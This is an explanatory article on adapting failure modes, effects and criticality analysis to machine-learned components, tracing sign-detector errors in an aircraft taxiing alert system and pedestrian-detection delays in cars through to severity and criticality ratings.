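# Tracing the effects and criticality of machine-learning errors through a system's architecture

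## What FMECA asks, and what changes when the part is a learned model

Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is a method for working out, before a system goes into service, how its parts could fail and which failures matter most. The analyst takes one part at a time, lists every distinct way it can fail, traces the effects of each failure up through the design to the whole system and the people near it, and ranks the results. Engineers devised the method for hardware such as valves, pumps and circuit boards. A machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples instead of from hand-written rules, can occupy the same place in a design as one of these parts. The analyst can ask the same questions about it, but several of the usual answers no longer hold.

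### Origin and present standard

The US military issued the first FMECA procedure, MIL-P-1629, in November 1949, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *FMEA/FMECA*, and NASA used the method in the Apollo programme in the 1960s. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a handbook on the military method, credits NASA with the invention, which is hard to reconcile with the 1949 date. Most of the vocabulary in use today appears in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, which the department withdrew in 1998. The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60812, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018).

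The 1980 standard explicitly excludes software. The IEC standard covers hardware, software, processes and human action in any combination, but it is generic and gives no specific guidance on safety. An analyst can therefore apply the IEC method to a learned model, but must take the criteria for what is safe enough from the relevant industry's standards.

The C that distinguishes FMECA from FMEA stands for criticality. In the military scheme, an FMEA identifies failure modes, their effects and the severity of those effects. Adding a criticality analysis, which accounts for how often each failure occurs, makes it an FMECA. For the IEC, an analysis becomes an FMECA once it ranks failure modes by severity, alone or combined with another factor, though the IEC also uses "FMEA" for both kinds. In practice, many engineers treat the names as synonyms.

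### The worksheet

The analysis is a table with one row for each failure mode. In the Department of Defense format, the columns hold an identification number, the item, its function, the failure mode and its causes, the mission phase or operating mode, the effects, how the failure is detected, the compensating provisions (design features or operator actions that reduce the effects), a severity class and remarks. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds columns for the failure rate and risk-reduction measures.

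A failure mode is a distinct way in which a part's output can be wrong or absent, and it can be defined only against a stated requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes are no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too much. A broken seal or a worn bearing is a cause and belongs in another column of the worksheet. The military standard includes a checklist for finding modes that an analyst might overlook, such as operating too early, operating intermittently and failing to stop.

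The effects column has three levels. The **local effect** is what the failure does to the part's output. The **next-higher effect** is what it does to the subsystem that uses that output. The **end effect** is what it does to the whole system and the people around it. An analyst who jumps straight from the part to the end effect tends to miss anything in between that might stop the failure or make it worse.

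**Severity** is the class of harm assigned to the end effect. The Department of Defense uses four classes: catastrophic (possible death or loss of the aircraft, ship or other system), critical (severe injury or major damage), marginal (minor injury or damage) and minor (no injury or damage, only unscheduled repair). The analyst rates the worst potential consequence. Lundteigen and Rausand limit this to the worst realistic consequence. The limit matters because almost any failure could kill someone in unlikely enough circumstances.

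Here is a conventional row. The 15-second closing limit comes from Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a shutdown valve; the other entries are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Shutdown valve on the inlet of a pressure vessel |
| Function | Close within 15 seconds of a shutdown signal |
| Operating mode | Open, waiting for a signal |
| Failure mode | Sticks open |
| Cause | Corrosion, or debris on the valve seat |
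| Local effect | Fluid continues to flow through the valve |
| Next-higher effect | The shutdown system cannot isolate the vessel |
| End effect | Pressure exceeds the vessel's limit; possible rupture and deaths nearby |
| Detection | None in normal running; a functional test or a real shutdown reveals it |
| Compensating provision | Separate pressure-relief valve |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Failure rate | From test and service records for valves of this type |

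The valve can stay stuck for a year without hurting anyone if it never needs to close. Harm occurs only if there is a **demand**, an occasion on which the system must respond correctly, and the relief valve also fails. Under the military standard, the analyst ordinarily treats each failure as the only one in the system, but if nobody can detect the failure, the analyst must also consider a second failure that could combine with it. If the part is itself a safety device or a backup, the analyst must also assume that the problem it is meant to handle has occurred.

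Even with that rule, FMECA handles combinations of failures poorly. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an analyst who considers failures one at a time may overlook important pairs, that human error is hard to fit into the table, and that FMECA does not provide a model for calculating the probability of an event. The analyst needs a fault tree or something similar for that calculation.

**Criticality** combines how severe a failure's end effect is with how often the failure leads to it. Without failure data, the analyst sorts failure modes into bands from frequent to extremely unlikely. If data are available, the analyst can use the military standard's formula, which multiplies the part's failure rate by several factors, including the probability that the failure produces the harm in question.

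### Nothing breaks

The valve worked when it left the factory and then something happened to it. A trained model has no equivalent history. If a neural network misses a road sign in a certain image today, it would have missed the sign in that image on the day of delivery. Lundteigen and Rausand have a term for the hardware version of this. A design or installation mistake can leave an item unable to do its job although no part of it has ever failed, and they call that state a systematic fault. Wrong outputs from a model belong in the same family, with the difference that nobody wrote the mistake down as a line of code that a reviewer could find. ("Error" from here on means a wrong output from a model. Reliability engineers also use the word for a deviation that is still within tolerance.)

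Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts this in mathematical form. A model that has stopped learning is a fixed rule $f$ that assigns an output to every input. Feed it the same input twice and the same output comes out twice, right both times or wrong both times. The model itself contributes no chance at all. Chance enters through the inputs, because nobody knows which ones the world will present. If $P(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ arrives, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 when the model's output for $x$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, then the model's probability of failure is

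$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

In words: add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong.

A learned model's failure probability depends on the mix of inputs it receives. If a sign detector fails on every image in which the sun is low behind the sign, and only on those, its failure probability is 0.02 per image at an airport where they make up 2% of all sign images. The same detector has a failure probability of 0.10 at an airport where they make up 10%. A failure probability given without a description of the mix is therefore close to meaningless. That description is part of the **operational design domain** (ODD), the conditions in which the component is specified to work. Pai makes a careful account of how often each kind of input occurs a key requirement of defining an ODD, and notes that the failure probability may shift if the mix changes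 over the years.

Assigning such a probability breaks with aviation custom, in which safety engineers give failure probabilities to hardware but rely on a rigorous development process for software. Pai justifies the exception with the sum above, arguing that a long-run frequency of wrong outputs exists whether or not anything random happens inside the model. That seems right, but the frequency still has to be measured.

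Several columns of the worksheet need different entries for a learned model. In the "cause" column, the analyst replaces corrosion or fatigue with a description of the troublesome inputs, such as low sun, faded paint or a sign half hidden by a parked vehicle. For the "failure rate" column, the Department of Defense could refer its contractors to a handbook of rates for electronic parts, but no handbook could give a single rate for a network because its failure rate depends on the inputs.

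"Detection" gets harder too. A detector that misses a sign outputs "no sign", which is also its correct output thousands of times an hour on empty stretches of road, so nothing in the output marks it as wrong. A spare also becomes much less useful as a compensating provision. A second copy of the same network, running on a second computer and fed the same images, protects against a computer failure but repeats every wrong output of the first.

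A detector's errors on images from a moving camera also tend to cluster. Successive images resemble one another, and Pai describes them as a correlated series, in which each image comes from the same process as its neighbours and is not independent of them. Whatever defeats the detector in one image, such as glare, is probably still there in the next. The errors need not form an unbroken run, because two nearly identical images can still produce different outputs. At ten images a second, for example, a detector delivers 36,000 outputs an hour and may get nearly all of them right, but a hundred errors in the ten seconds before a turning are a very different hazard from a hundred scattered over the hour.

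### The running example: no-entry signs on a taxiway

Pai works with an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from an earlier case study. The system detects the no-entry signs that mark restricted areas while the aircraft taxis. It is meant to keep the aircraft from entering a prohibited area, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction, or moving onto a surface not meant for aircraft, such as an intersecting road.

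Data pass through the system in a single line:

1. A forward-facing **camera** on the aircraft sends a video signal.
2. **Pre-processing** turns the signal into a sequence of images of the kind on which the developers trained the network.
3. The **sign detector**, a deep convolutional neural network running on its own hardware, reports for each image whether it has found a no-entry sign. Its training took place beforehand, and it does not learn in use.
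4. **Detection confirmation** collects a fixed number of successive reports and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive, in whatever order they came.
5. The **braking controller** receives the confirmation and sends an alert onward. It can also command the brakes directly, a function that Pai leaves out of the analysis.
6. The **flight warning system** presents the alert in the cockpit.
7. The **pilot** slows or stops the aircraft.

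Pre-processing, detector and confirmation together form the **ML component**, which is one or more trained models and the processing they need before and after, treated as one unit. Aviation documents often use the term "ML constituent". What counts as a failure depends on where the analyst draws the component's boundary. One missed image is a detector error, but the component fails only when the confirmation step produces no confirmation.

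The line has no second channel, so the loss or malfunction of any element compromises all of it. But in Pai's version, the pilot's own eyes are still the first protection against a wrong turn, and the system adds a second layer for when the crew is distracted. A missed sign is therefore like the stuck valve, because it does harm only when combined with another failure, in this case a human one.

### Terms for the rest of the analysis

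The remaining terms, with examples from the taxiing aircraft, follow below. The monitor, the envelope and the fallback are hypothetical additions to Pai's system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misdetection | A missed object (false negative) or a reported object that is not there (false positive) | A missed sign; an alert on a clear taxiway |
| Error persistence | How long, or over how many consecutive inputs, an error continues | Glare hides the sign for twenty images in a row |
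| Fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) | The shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts | From the first missed image to the moment the aircraft passes the sign |
| Failure condition | Aviation's term for a hazardous state of the aircraft that failures cause or help to cause | No alert near a restricted area |
| Quantitative safety objective | The highest acceptable average probability of a failure condition | A ceiling on missing alerts per flight hour |
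| Assurance level | The rigour of development required of a function or item, set by the severity of its failure | Stricter development if a missed sign could kill |
| Common-cause failure | One cause that makes two or more channels fail together | Fog in front of two cameras |
| Runtime monitor | A function that checks inputs or outputs in operation and flags suspected errors | A check for overexposed images |
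| Safety envelope | A set of states or actions that a separate, simpler function keeps the system within | A speed limit near restricted areas on the airport map |
| Fallback function | The function that takes over when the ML component is rejected or unavailable | An alert based on satellite position and the map |
| Coverage | The share of dangerous errors that a mitigation detects and handles in time | The share of missed signs for which the map-based alert still leaves room to stop |

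### The order of the work

The analyst first traces a wrong output from the component to its end effect, because severity belongs to the end effect, and then rates that severity. The third step is to work out how long the error must last to do that harm. The analyst needs this duration to know which probability to compute, since an error lasting one image and an error lasting three seconds have different frequencies and perhaps different consequences. Next the analyst credits the mitigations, including the pilot, for the errors they would catch in time, and finally rates the criticality. A retrained model is a different $f$, so the analyst must repeat the process from the first step.

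## Following a model error from its output to the system's behaviour

A model's wrong output can cause harm only when another part of the system acts on it or fails to act because of it. To trace an error, the analyst follows the output along each connection in the design and records what happens to it, ending with any effect on the aircraft and the people near it. The analyst finds most of this information at the interfaces, where one unit passes data to the next.

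### The tracing procedure

1. Draw the data flow and number every connection. Pai numbers six in the braking system: the video signal (1), the prepared images (2), the detector's report on each image (3), the confirmation of a sign (4), the alert to the flight warning system (5) and the command to the brakes (6). "No confirmation on flow 4" is a precise entry. "Detection failure" could refer to flow 3, 4 or 5.
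2. Fix the component's boundary, and with it the flow that counts as the component's output.
3. List the ways in which that output can deviate from what it should be.
4. Take one deviation across the next interface. Does the receiving unit block it, delay it, change it into a different deviation or amplify it? If none of these, it passes through as it is. Record the design feature that justifies the answer.
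5. Continue until the trace reaches the aircraft and the people near it. Where a flow branches, follow every branch.

For the third step, analysts borrow guide words from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes these words, such as "no", "too much" and "too little", as a systematic list of ways to deviate from the design intention. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, apply them to an automated car that should brake for a stationary vehicle, and get no braking, less braking than needed and more braking than needed. For a detector, five deviations cover most cases:

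| Deviation | On flow 4 of the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Omission | A sign is in view and no confirmation comes |
| Commission | A confirmation comes and there is no sign |
| Wrong value | The sign is real but its reported position is wrong |
| Late | The confirmation comes after the time allotted to it |
| Wrong class | The component reports a no-entry sign as some other sign |

Pai's network can only distinguish a no-entry sign from no sign, so a wrong class is always an omission or a commission. A detector that reads many kinds of sign needs the separate entry for a wrong class, because mistaking a no-entry sign for another sign both omits the real sign and reports one that does not exist.

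The fourth step takes the most work. The sign detector's confirmation step requires six positive reports out of twelve successive ones, so it blocks a single missed image. A longer run of misses that then ends may only delay the confirmation. If misses fill most of the window, the confirmation step turns a series of wrong reports into one missing confirmation.

Driving gives a clear example of amplification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second and needs to brake at only 1 m/s² to stop in time. They interrupt the braking for 1.9 seconds, as a missed detection might. When braking resumes, the car needs 2 m/s² because it is closer to the obstacle and travelling faster than it should be, and later correct outputs do not restore the lost distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a machine's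 action changes its surroundings and therefore what its sensors pick up in the next cycle. A trace that follows only the data will miss this effect, so the analyst should also record how each deviation changes speed, position and remaining distance.

Whether a system blocks an error usually depends on conditions. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models a driving system in which two different sensors, each with its own detection software, look for the same objects. It lets error propagation deviate from perfect logic by a few percent, because an object-level model leaves out pixel-level details that can decide whether an error gets through. The data do not come from a real vehicle, so the percentages mean little outside the example. Qualifying "blocked" is still worthwhile, because someone can check an entry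 such as "blocked if no more than six of the twelve reports are misses".

### Where the component ends

Pai adapted the analysis that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues published in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). Pai says they treated only the sign detector as the ML component and placed the step that confirms a sign, which they called tracking, in the braking controller. Pai moves this step into the ML component, arguing that it is closely coupled to sign detection and inseparable from it.

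Suppose glare hides the sign in nine of the twelve images. With the earlier boundary, the component's output is flow 3, so the local effect is nine wrong reports. The next-higher effect is that the controller does not confirm the sign and sends no alert. With Pai's boundary, the nine wrong reports are internal to the component, so the local effect is the missing confirmation on flow 4. The next-higher effect is that the controller sends no alert.

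The two worksheets differ more for a single missed image. Under the earlier boundary, the miss is a component failure that the controller absorbs, whereas under Pai's boundary it is not a component failure.

The boundary also determines what a safety requirement can cover. With the wider boundary, Pai can require that the component confirm a sign in nearly every taxi operation in which one appears. With the earlier boundary, the requirement has to concern single images, and the component's developers could meet it in full while a badly chosen threshold in someone else's controller discarded good detections. The wider boundary seems better here because missing a sign in a single image has no safety significance by itself.

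Its drawback is that flow 3 is no longer visible. If another unit reads the reports on single images directly, such as a cockpit display that outlines each sign as the camera picks it up, those reports are a second output of the component and need their own rows. The camera also stays outside Pai's boundary. Pai assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and sends its images in the right order, so a full worksheet needs separate rows for a dirty lens or a frozen picture.

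The analyst has to keep the same boundary throughout the worksheet. If it moves, the analyst can count the same protection twice. For example, the confirmation step could make the local effect milder in one column and then appear under compensating provisions as though it were an extra safeguard.

### Loss and malfunction

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on showing that aircraft systems are safe, the word "failure" covers both loss of function and malfunction. A function is lost when it is unavailable, as when the detector's computer has no power and sends nothing. It malfunctions when it runs and does the wrong thing. A model's wrong outputs are malfunctions, because it takes a working computer to produce them. (The FAA keeps the word "error" for mistakes by crews, maintenance staff and developers, so a worksheet meant for a regulator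 should define it.)

A missing alert is easy to mistake for loss of the system, because nothing appears in the cockpit in either case. Pai says that Dmitriev and colleagues made this mistake. They listed loss and malfunction of the alert as separate failure conditions, but counted only a false alert as a malfunction and treated a missing alert as equivalent to loss. Pai splits malfunction into two states that cannot occur together, an alert when none is required and no alert when one is required, and points out that an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both operational.

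The earlier analysis included missed signs in its fault tree, under "loss". The problem arises when someone fills in the rest of the row from its heading. The entries below are illustrative.

| Column | Missing alert entered as a loss | Missing alert entered as a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Alert function unavailable | Alert function running, but silent with a sign in view |
| Cause | Fault in power, computer or wiring | Low sun, faded paint, a sign half hidden by a vehicle |
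| Detection | Self-test, or the absence of a status message | None, unless the crew see the sign |
| Compensating provision | Spare computer; a message telling the crew that the system is off | The pilot's own lookout; an alert from a map and satellite position |
| Failure rate | From hardware records | From misses on images that match the operating conditions |

Every entry in the middle column makes sense for a computer that has stopped working, but none helps when the detector misses a sign. The expensive entry, a spare computer, would repeat every miss. The malfunction row lists only false alerts, so a reviewer who reads it will find needless stops and may conclude that a malfunctioning detector is mainly a nuisance.

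In this example the mistake does not affect the severity rating, because the earlier analysis gave both failure conditions the same class, and Pai keeps its probability budgets. The mistake would affect the rating in a system that warns the crew of a loss but not of a malfunction.

The design of the interface can also make a loss harder to distinguish from an omission. If the detector stops and the confirmation step treats each missing report as a negative one, a loss on flow 3 becomes an omission on flow 4, with no indication that anything has stopped. The same happens if flow 4 carries a message only when there is a sign to confirm, because the controller then cannot distinguish a stopped component from a clear taxiway. A regular message meaning "running, no sign" solves both problems, but it does not reveal a sign that the detector missed, because the message would be the same in that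 case.

### Writing the rules down

Rows of prose become hard to check once a design has more than a few units. Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (FPTN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, replaces them with logical expressions. For each unit, the analyst lists the deviations that can enter it and those that can leave it, then writes an expression for each outgoing deviation in terms of the incoming ones and the unit's own faults. Lisagor (2010) classes FPTN as a "failure logic modelling" method.

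For the sign detector, let $O$ stand for an omission and $C$ for a commission, with the flow number as a subscript. Let $M$ mean that at least seven of the twelve reports miss a sign in view, $W$ that at least six report a sign that is not there, and $L_3$ that the reports have stopped and the confirmation step counts them as negative. $F$ and $G$ are a unit's own faults, $F$ those that suppress an alert and $G$ those that create one. With $\lor$ for "or", the rules are

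$$O_4 = M \lor L_3, \qquad O_5 = O_4 \lor F_{\text{controller}}, \qquad O_{\text{cockpit}} = O_5 \lor F_{\text{warning}}$$

$$C_4 = W, \qquad C_5 = C_4 \lor G_{\text{controller}}, \qquad C_{\text{cockpit}} = C_5 \lor G_{\text{warning}}$$

Substituting each omission rule into the next gives

$$O_{\text{cockpit}} = M \lor L_3 \lor F_{\text{controller}} \lor F_{\text{warning}}$$

Any one of the four is enough to leave the cockpit silent, because the line has no second channel. For an aircraft to enter a restricted area, $O_{\text{cockpit}}$ must be true and the pilot must also fail to see the sign. A single missed image does not appear in these expressions, because the confirmation step stops it from propagating.

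Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies (HiP-HOPS) is a method whose software does the substituting automatically. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes three phases. In modelling, the engineer attaches failure rules to the design's components and can group components into subsystems. In synthesis, the software joins the rules into a model of how failures spread through the system. In analysis, it finds the smallest combinations of failures that cause the outcome and, given failure data, calculates how often the system fails or is unavailable. The paper also applied HiP-HOPS to an industrial safety shutdown system, and the results matched a reference model in a separate fault-tree program. The software can also produce FMECA tables, as *Formal FT-based Cause-Consequence Reliability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2021) did for a solar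 and a steam power plant.

These trials used conventional equipment, and the agreement between two programs is evidence that the software assembles rules correctly. The analyst still has to judge whether a rule is true of a given confirmation step. The software saves work when the design changes. If the developers raise the threshold from six positive reports to eight, the analyst edits two definitions and the software rebuilds everything that depends on them.

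Yes-or-no rules leave out fading. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), which deals with the software modules of a self-driving vehicle, models the spread of errors as a rate:

$$\lambda(t) = \sum_{t_j < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_j)}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which propagated errors occur in the downstream module at time $t$, and the $t_j$ are the times of earlier errors upstream. Each upstream error immediately raises the rate by $\alpha$, and the rise then decays at a speed set by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 2 per second, about 14% of the rise remains after one second. The rise decays because the vehicle's decisions depend mainly on its newest data, so fresh inputs correct or override old errors.

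That is plausible for a planner that makes a new choice with each image. It does not fit the sign detector, where a missed image keeps its full weight until it leaves the twelve-image window and then has none. It also does not fit the braking car, which never recovers the lost distance. Before using such a formula, an analyst should find out how the receiving unit stores past inputs.

### Five errors traced

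The table uses Pai's boundary, so the local effect is always an effect on flow 4. The end effects are illustrative and assume the alert-only system, except where the table mentions automatic braking or automatic taxiing. The severity column is empty because the severity class depends on speed, traffic and what the crew can still do.

| Error | Local effect | Next-higher effect | End effect | Severity |
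|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed image | None; enough of the other reports are positive and the component confirms the sign | None | None | |
| A run of missed images | No confirmation while the sign is in view | Controller sends no alert; every unit reports itself healthy | Crew get no warning. If they have also missed the sign, the aircraft enters the restricted area and may meet oncoming traffic | |
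| A false sign, repeated over at least six reports | Confirmation with no sign present | Controller sends an alert; with automatic braking, it may also command the brakes | Crew slow or stop on a clear taxiway. With automatic braking, an abrupt stop, with a risk to anyone standing in the cabin | |
| A late output | Correct confirmation, after the allotted time | Controller sends the alert late | Crew brake, but the aircraft may come to rest beyond the sign | |
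| A wrong position | Correct confirmation; the position attached to it is wrong | None for the alert, which does not use the position. An automatic taxiing function would place the sign on the wrong taxiway | Normal warning. With automatic taxiing, the aircraft may turn into the closed taxiway | |

The row for one missed image records that somebody considered the case and found a reason it causes no harm. That reason no longer holds if the threshold changes or another unit begins to read flow 3.

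Pai gives a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and braking at 6 m/s². With these figures, the aircraft covers about 66 metres between the alert and a standstill, so an alert that comes any closer to the sign is too late. If the alert comes 50 metres before the sign, the aircraft stops about 16 metres past it.

Testing and operation treat a wrong position differently. Pai counts a detection as a hit only if the box the network draws around the sign is also correct, and counts anything else as a miss. But Pai describes no check of the box at the confirmation step, so in operation a positive report with a badly placed box would presumably count towards the six. This errs on the safe side for the alert. For a function that steers by the position, the test result would include the error, but the worksheet would have no row for it unless the analyst had added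 one.

The last interface in each trace is between the warning system and a person, and it should be analysed in the same way as the others. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) analyses interfaces of this kind in an invented air traffic control system. It lists each interaction between people and machines in the task of setting a landing order, applies a stock list of failure modes to each, and traces a faulty recommendation through the decisions that follow. It offers no fixed method, on the ground that the analysis is specific to each system, but it observes that some design patterns amplify failures and others dampen them. A cockpit alert can amplify a failure because crews who have had several false alerts may respond more slowly to a true one, so the row for a false sign should mention its effect on later alerts.

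Every row of an FMEA begins with an output that deviates from its requirement, so the analysis misses accidents in which no output deviates. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects more broadly that FMEA targets defects in components and does not account for failures that emerge from the system as a whole. This understates the end-effect column, which records effects on the whole system, but the objection holds for these accidents. Suppose the tail of the aircraft in front hides a no-entry sign until the sign is 40 metres away. The detector finds the sign in every image that shows it, the confirmation arrives within its allotted time, and the alert sounds. Every output meets its requirement, but the aircraft cannot stop in 40 metres. To find this case, an analyst would have to start from the outcome and ask how an aircraft could enter a restricted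 area.

### Common tracing errors

Analysts often make the mistake of stopping at an entry such as "accuracy falls in rain". Accuracy is an average over many images, and no unit in the aircraft receives it. The controller either receives a confirmation or doesn't, so the analyst has to ask what the component sends in rain. The component might miss signs behind water on the lens or report false ones from reflections on wet paving, and those errors belong in different rows.

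Published lists of AI failures can encourage this mistake. The "AI-FMEA" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers problems such as covariate shift (a change in the mix of inputs), miscalibration (confidence scores that do not match how often the model is right) and timeouts. Its table connects failure modes to typical causes, observable signals and engineering controls. An analyst can draw on it to fill in the cause and detection columns, but still has to trace the effects through the particular system's architecture.

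Others go too far in one step and write "missed sign: collision". This hides the points at which someone could have stopped the error. It also gives nearly every row the same end effect, so the worksheet can't be used to rank the errors. In a self-driving car the chain is often longer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a perception error that causes an error in predicting how other road users will move, then an error in planning, and finally dangerous behaviour by the vehicle.

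The hardest mistake to notice in a written analysis is following the output to one use and forgetting the others. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that reads airport signs and three uses for it: showing signs to pilots on a display, triggering cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and guiding an aircraft that taxis itself. The paper proposes the least rigorous development for the display and the most rigorous for self-taxiing, although both rely on the same kind of sign reading. The braking command that Pai leaves out of the analysis is another use of the output. If an operator later switches on automatic braking, the row for a false sign will be out of date even though the model has not changed.

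Units that use the same output also go wrong together. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that a shared dependency lets one defect reach everything that relies on it at once. A missed sign could leave the alert silent, the brakes off and the display blank at the same time, so a crew member who checked one against another would be falsely reassured. The analyst should therefore use the interface documents to find every unit that receives the flow, trace the deviation to each, and add a row for the case in which all of them act on the same wrong output.

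## Rating severity when harm depends on the situation

The severity of each of the five traced errors depends on the situation, even when the error and its path through the architecture stay the same. With the late alert, an aircraft moving at 30 knots stops 16 metres past the no-entry sign, but at 15 knots the same pilot and brakes would stop it about 22 metres short. Stopping 16 metres past the sign may result in a collision or only an awkward radio call, depending on whether another aircraft is coming the other way.

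### One late detection, several outcomes

Road traffic makes the problem easier to see, because speeds, distances and the people in the way vary more than on a taxiway. Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians and its detector finds one half a second late. The pedestrian was 15 metres ahead when the detection was due, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the detection comes. The speed at impact is

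$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its braking, $d$ the distance and $\tau$ the delay. The car covers $v\tau$ metres before it starts to brake and has only the remaining distance in which to slow down. If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use an equation of the same form in describing the safety analysis behind BMW's first system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams.

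| Situation | Detection on time | Detection half a second late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops 10.7 m short | Stops 6.5 m short |
| 50 km/h | Stops 2.9 m short | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian 25 m ahead | Stops 12.9 m short | Stops 6.0 m short |
| 60 km/h | Hits at 22 km/h | Hits at 47 km/h |
| 50 km/h, wet road, braking at 5 m/s² | Hits at 24 km/h | Hits at 38 km/h |

On a dry road with the pedestrian 15 metres away, the delay does no harm up to about 43 km/h. Above about 56 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian even if the detector works perfectly, so the analyst should attribute only the increase in impact speed to the error.

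Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian who does not exist, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h. If no one is behind, the passengers get a jolt. But suppose another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard. The following car hits the stationary car at about 28 km/h. If the gap is more than 14 metres, the following car stops in time.

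The two collisions happen at nearly the same speed but differ in severity. Accident statistics relate injury to the change in velocity that a crash causes, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest estimating severity from that change. When two cars of equal weight collide and stay together, each changes speed by half the impact speed, here 14 km/h, and seat belts and bodywork protect the people inside. A pedestrian is so much lighter than the car that the pedestrian's speed changes by close to the full 29 km/h.

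The two cases also differ in who can intervene. An attentive driver might brake for the real pedestrian before the detector does. In the false alarm, the outcome depends mostly on the driver behind, because the braking car stops in 1.7 seconds.

### How to record it

The simplest entry is a single row that rates late detection of a pedestrian as catastrophic, its worst credible effect. It takes a minute to write and is unlikely to understate the harm. But when errors are rated this way, nearly every row ends up in the top severity class, as with entries like "missed sign: collision". The row also doesn't show what may be the easiest remedy, a 40 km/h limit on streets where people step out, which would make the half-second delay harmless at 15 metres.

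The analyst can instead write one row for each class of scenario. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) does this for an unmanned depot vehicle. It separates speeds below 10 mph, at which the vehicle stops within 10 metres, from speeds of 10 to 25 mph, at which it needs more room to stop and could kill someone. It also separates depots that keep people out of the vehicle's zones from depots that do not. With eight hazards, that gives up to 32 combinations to rate. A public road needs many more, and the ratings then depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between classes.

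Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, show both the value of splitting situations into types and the danger in the boundaries between them. They modelled a car on multi-lane roads and let its perception overlook one hazard in a thousand, in one type of situation at a time. Misses between intersections added more to the risk of an accident than misses at intersections when the car was travelling at high speed, but less at low speed. When the car could overlook hazards in every situation, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%, and the probability of a minor one was 0.12%.

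Popov and colleagues call an accident serious if the car was travelling faster than 15 m/s, a threshold they took from statistics on collisions between cars. The car in the pedestrian example is travelling at 13.9 m/s, which is below the threshold. The threshold is reasonable for their model, which covers only four-wheeled vehicles, but an analyst who applied it to a city street would classify hitting a pedestrian at 29 km/h (about 8 m/s) as a minor accident.

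The most complete way to record severity is as a distribution of outcomes. Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, each with its own speed, detection distances and vehicle masses, and convert every impact into a probability of injury. They treat detection distance as continuous because a pass/fail threshold would count every late detection as a total failure, even one that only slightly raised the collision speed. In their example, about 5.6 encounters in 100,000 lead to a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is more than seven times the rate they assume for human drivers in all situations together. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the simulation still shows that the car's own speed affects the risk most and that more precise brake control would hardly help. Both findings would be hard to see in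 a worksheet row.

Simulation requires a large amount of traffic data, a model of injuries and someone competent to check both. If its results are reduced to a single average, that average can hide that most of the deaths come from a small part of the distribution. For most worksheets, the best compromise is a separate row for each scenario class, provided that the boundaries between classes are calculated. In the pedestrian example, they would fall at 43 and 56 km/h. Simulation is worth the effort for the few rows that account for most of the risk.

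### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 (2018), the car industry's standard on harm from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles, includes a scheme for rating such rows. The analyst pairs each hazardous behaviour with a situation and gives the pair three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
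| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in the situation, regardless of how often the detector fails. Results from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that draft these ratings, suggest that the type of road alone doesn't determine exposure either. Its simple rule-based baseline, which starts from one fixed exposure class for roads and another for car parks, did worse on exposure than all 18 language-model configurations. Comparable rules for severity beat 12 of the 18.

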